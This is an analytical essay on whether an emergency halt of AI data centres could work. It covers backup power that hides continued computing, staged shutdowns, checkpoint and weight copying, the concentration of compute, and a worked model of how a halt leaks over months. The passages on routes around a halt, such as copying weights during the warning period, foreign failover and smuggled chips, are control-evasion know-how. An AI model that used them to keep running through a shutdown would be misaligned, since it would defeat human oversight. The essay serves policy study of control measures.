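When a power line in northern Virginia failed on July 22, 2026, local data centres switched themselves to backup power, which matters a lot for any plan to halt AI by cutting electricity. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes the local utility's preliminary account. A conductor came loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and the line's protective equipment cleared each fault within a few hundredths of a second. But the data centres had detected abnormal voltage, and their switch to backup power took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid.

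The loss of so much demand pushed the voltage up. According to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, this caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. Total demand in PJM's area fell by 3,779 MW in 65 seconds, the largest event of its kind there. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60. Operators turned down power stations and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

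The computers probably kept running almost without interruption. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that batteries take over so quickly that a data centre can keep working "without dropping a transaction". Nearly 4 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid, so anyone watching only the grid's figures might have concluded that the computing had stopped.

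Backup power can also last for hours. In July 2024 a similar fault in the same region removed about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand from the grid, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Savalia reports that about 1,260 MW of this stayed off the grid for hours. Some data centres switch to backup power after the third voltage dip within a minute and stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid.

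If a government cut off one group of data centres, neighbouring ones might therefore switch from the grid to their own generators, without anyone ordering them to, and keep computing. Grid meter readings would then greatly overstate the halt. To verify a halt, inspectors would need to measure power inside the building, close to the chips, or check the generators as well as the grid connection.

### Stopping fast without harming the grid

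A sudden nationwide halt could remove several times as much demand as the Virginia event did. Epoch AI puts the total capacity of the 99 large AI data centres in its database at 20.4 GW, including cooling, and says such sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Cutting them all off at once would therefore remove roughly 12 to 16 GW of demand. They are spread over several grids, and some are outside the United States, so no single grid would lose all of that demand. But 15 are in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid.

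Grid regulators are trying to prevent sudden losses of this kind. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert after events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing demand disappeared within seconds (Cuthrell, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, 2026). NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) says planning studies had not predicted these losses. Texas now requires large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances (ERCOT, *Trending Topic Ride Through*, 2026). A site that can't do this could have to disconnect until it complies, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*.

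If every operator used software to cancel every job in the same second, electricity demand would still fall abruptly, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. Power stations could adjust much more easily to a halt spread over 30 to 60 minutes, with different sites stopping at different times. Savalia points out that large blocks of demand returning at once can also unbalance the grid, so the restart should be gradual too.

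But someone could copy the model during an hour's warning. Sending a terabyte of weights over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 80 seconds. The best sequence is probably to cut the site's outside connections, then end the dangerous computation, and then reduce power in stages. This would isolate the model within minutes and still give the grid time to adjust. The network operators and the power company would need to have practised this together, which none of the existing rules requires.

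### What a stopped training run loses

A training run can survive a sudden stop because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model and the other data needed to resume training from that point. They do this mainly because chips often fail in a large cluster. After a stop, the software loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since it was saved.

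Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour and saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden stop would destroy at most $200,000 of work. Idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so any halt longer than an hour would cost more in idle time than in lost work. In the 30 minutes that Texas allows, the developer could probably save a final checkpoint and lose almost nothing. Crusoe's warning about lost data is not very convincing for training, although its warning about hardware failures may be.

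Checkpoints also make it easier to evade a halt. Someone who copies the latest one can continue the run on another large cluster, possibly in another country, so officials would need to secure the checkpoints as well as stop the chips. Ordering the company to delete them would prevent copying, but it could destroy months of work and would be very hard to justify if the danger turned out to be a false alarm.

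Under a ban on only the largest training runs, many research experiments could also continue, and some of them would help make the next model more capable. Epoch AI found that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing for research and experiments rather than final training runs.

### Halting inference costs more than halting training

For a rough comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. In 2025 it divided its computing about evenly between serving users and research, including training. If the split is still about even, halting either half would waste about $68 million of computing a day.

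Only the inference halt would also cut off OpenAI's roughly one billion users. If they lost more than about 7 cents a day on average, their losses would exceed the cost of the idle computers. That seems very likely, because some users are businesses whose staff or products rely on the models all day. A training halt would mainly delay future products, and the cost of that delay would build up over months.

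Cloud outages give some idea of how an inference halt would spread, because one provider's failure can disable many companies with no direct connection to each other. In early 2026, attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain paralysed local financial services, among other things, according to *The Kinetic Frontier*, a CircleID opinion piece by Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's internet registry. But ordinary outages are a poor guide to losing every major AI service for a month, because they tend to end within hours and customers can wait or use a backup. There is no good estimate of what a month-long loss would cost.

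The scope of the halt matters at least as much as its length. Fable 5's users had an older model to fall back on in June. An order covering every large company's models would leave them nothing comparable, and the government would face immediate pressure to exempt hospitals, banks and its own agencies. A government that is unsure how serious a danger is could therefore halt training first, with fairly little disruption. That would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

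### How concentrated AI computing is

AI computing is concentrated enough that a few orders could cover most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government with authority over those five American companies might also be able to control their chips abroad.

The companies that build frontier models use a much smaller share. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, so the five developers used roughly 36 percent. The two sources may count computing differently, but Epoch AI also concludes that top developers probably do not use most of it. An order addressed only to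 these five could leave almost two-thirds of the world's capacity available to others.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44 percent of global AI computing. The database now covers 99 sites, and the five with the highest power, all in the United States, account for 28 percent of the hardware power at those 99. This concentration could make a halt easier, but by the September estimate more than half of the world's AI computing was outside the listed sites.

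The best figures by country are older. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch's data on chip owners, puts China's share at around 11 percent by power use. On either measure, an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the world's AI computing, but one without the United States would not.

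### Is AI easier to stop than a national network?

In some ways it should be, because the largest AI data centres are a few dozen enormous buildings that can't be moved quickly and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also draws on permits and company announcements. A government with legal powers of inspection could learn much more.

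Officials may also soon have a better list of whom to call. NERC is drafting rules that would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register. Wharton gives the threshold as 50 MW, while Savalia gives a draft figure of 20 MW. The rules are meant to protect the grid, but officials issuing an emergency AI order would need the same names and phone numbers.

The strongest reason to expect an AI halt to be harder than an internet shutdown is that it has to succeed in several countries. A government can black out its own internet without other countries' agreement, but it can't close a data centre abroad unless it has power over the owner. Cutting grid power might not be enough either, because data centres have backup generators on a scale that is rare in phone networks. Governments may also have less leverage over the owners than Egypt had over Vodafone, whose staff had good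 reason to fear the state. The owners are some of the richest companies in the world, and governments depend on their cloud services, so an American president who closed Amazon's or Microsoft's data centres might disable parts of the government.

The United States would probably find it easier to stop most of its large AI data centres than to black out its own internet, which has many providers. But a halt that stopped only most of them could still fail, because one percent of Stanford HAI's world total for AI computing capacity is equivalent to 171,000 H100s. By Barnett's estimate, that would be enough for a frontier training run if the chips were all in one place.

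### A worked example

The following country is invented. It hosts 70 percent of the world's relevant AI computing, its halt order covers 90 percent of that, and owners of 95 percent of the covered computing comply:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60

About 60 percent of the world's relevant computing stops, though officials could truthfully announce that 95 percent of the capacity covered by the order had shut down. Of the 40 percent still running, 30 percentage points are abroad, 7 are at home but outside the order, and 3 belong to owners who disobey. Based on Stanford HAI's total, those last 3 points alone would equal more than 500,000 H100s.

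In this example, better enforcement at home would help only a little, and less than an agreement with one other country. With perfect coverage and compliance, the country would still stop only 70 percent. If it instead persuaded a second country with 15 percent of the world's computing to issue an equally imperfect order, the two together would stop about 73 percent.

The halt then weakens. Suppose the government soon exempts hospitals, banks, defence and other important users, who need 10 of the 60 points it had stopped. Suppose also that domestic computing stays the same while foreign computing grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which Stanford HAI says the world total has grown since 2022.

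| Time | Computing still running, as a share of the world total before the halt |
|---|---|
| When the order takes effect | 40% |
| After exemptions | 50% |
| After three months | 61% |
| After six months | 75% |
| After ten months | 101% |

After ten months, the world would have as much AI computing running as before the halt. Without the order, the total would have grown to 270 percent of that level. Ten months could be valuable if the government wanted to slow progress while researchers worked on safety. But if it wanted to keep computing below a level it considered dangerous, the halt would have failed within the year.

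### What happens over days and months

Some work would start moving abroad within minutes. Huang describes services that run in several countries at once and automatically move work to another site if one is threatened. Companies design these systems to keep running when a site fails, and closing a building would have the same effect as a failure. A government that wanted to stop a particular model would need to order the developer to withdraw it everywhere, as the United States did in June, because closing the buildings on its own territory would not be enough.

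Over the next few days, customers would look for alternatives. Foreign companies might not have enough spare chips to serve all of them, so prices would probably rise and some users would go without. Higher prices would encourage foreign companies to add capacity, much as China's ban on Bitcoin mining made mining more profitable elsewhere.

The calculation above leaves out open-weight models, which would weaken the halt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open models about four months behind the best closed ones during the first part of 2026. If a halt froze the closed models and open developers elsewhere kept up their pace, anyone could download a model as capable as the frozen ones after about four months. It might take longer, because some open developers learn from the closed models' answers and would lose access to them. Once the weights were public, keeping large data centres switched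 off would matter much less, because running a single copy takes only a few chips.

The growth of foreign computing is the most uncertain assumption in the example, and it depends on who can buy chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. If the halting country stopped its own companies from buying more chips, the manufacturers could sell them abroad, and foreign computing might grow faster than 3.3-fold a year. If the halting country also persuaded Taiwan to restrict sales, growth might be very slow. China could not easily fill the gap, because Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

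Smugglers also get chips past export restrictions. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, which is a small share of the world total but at the top of Barnett's range for a frontier training run.

Barnett and colleagues consider a more direct solution, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They rate verification of chip factory shutdowns highly for readiness, since satellites and electricity monitoring can detect a shutdown and rival states would not need to inspect each other's software. In the example, a moratorium would hold the running share at about 50 percent instead of letting it double in ten months. It would not affect chips already in use, and every country with an advanced chip factory would have to take part.
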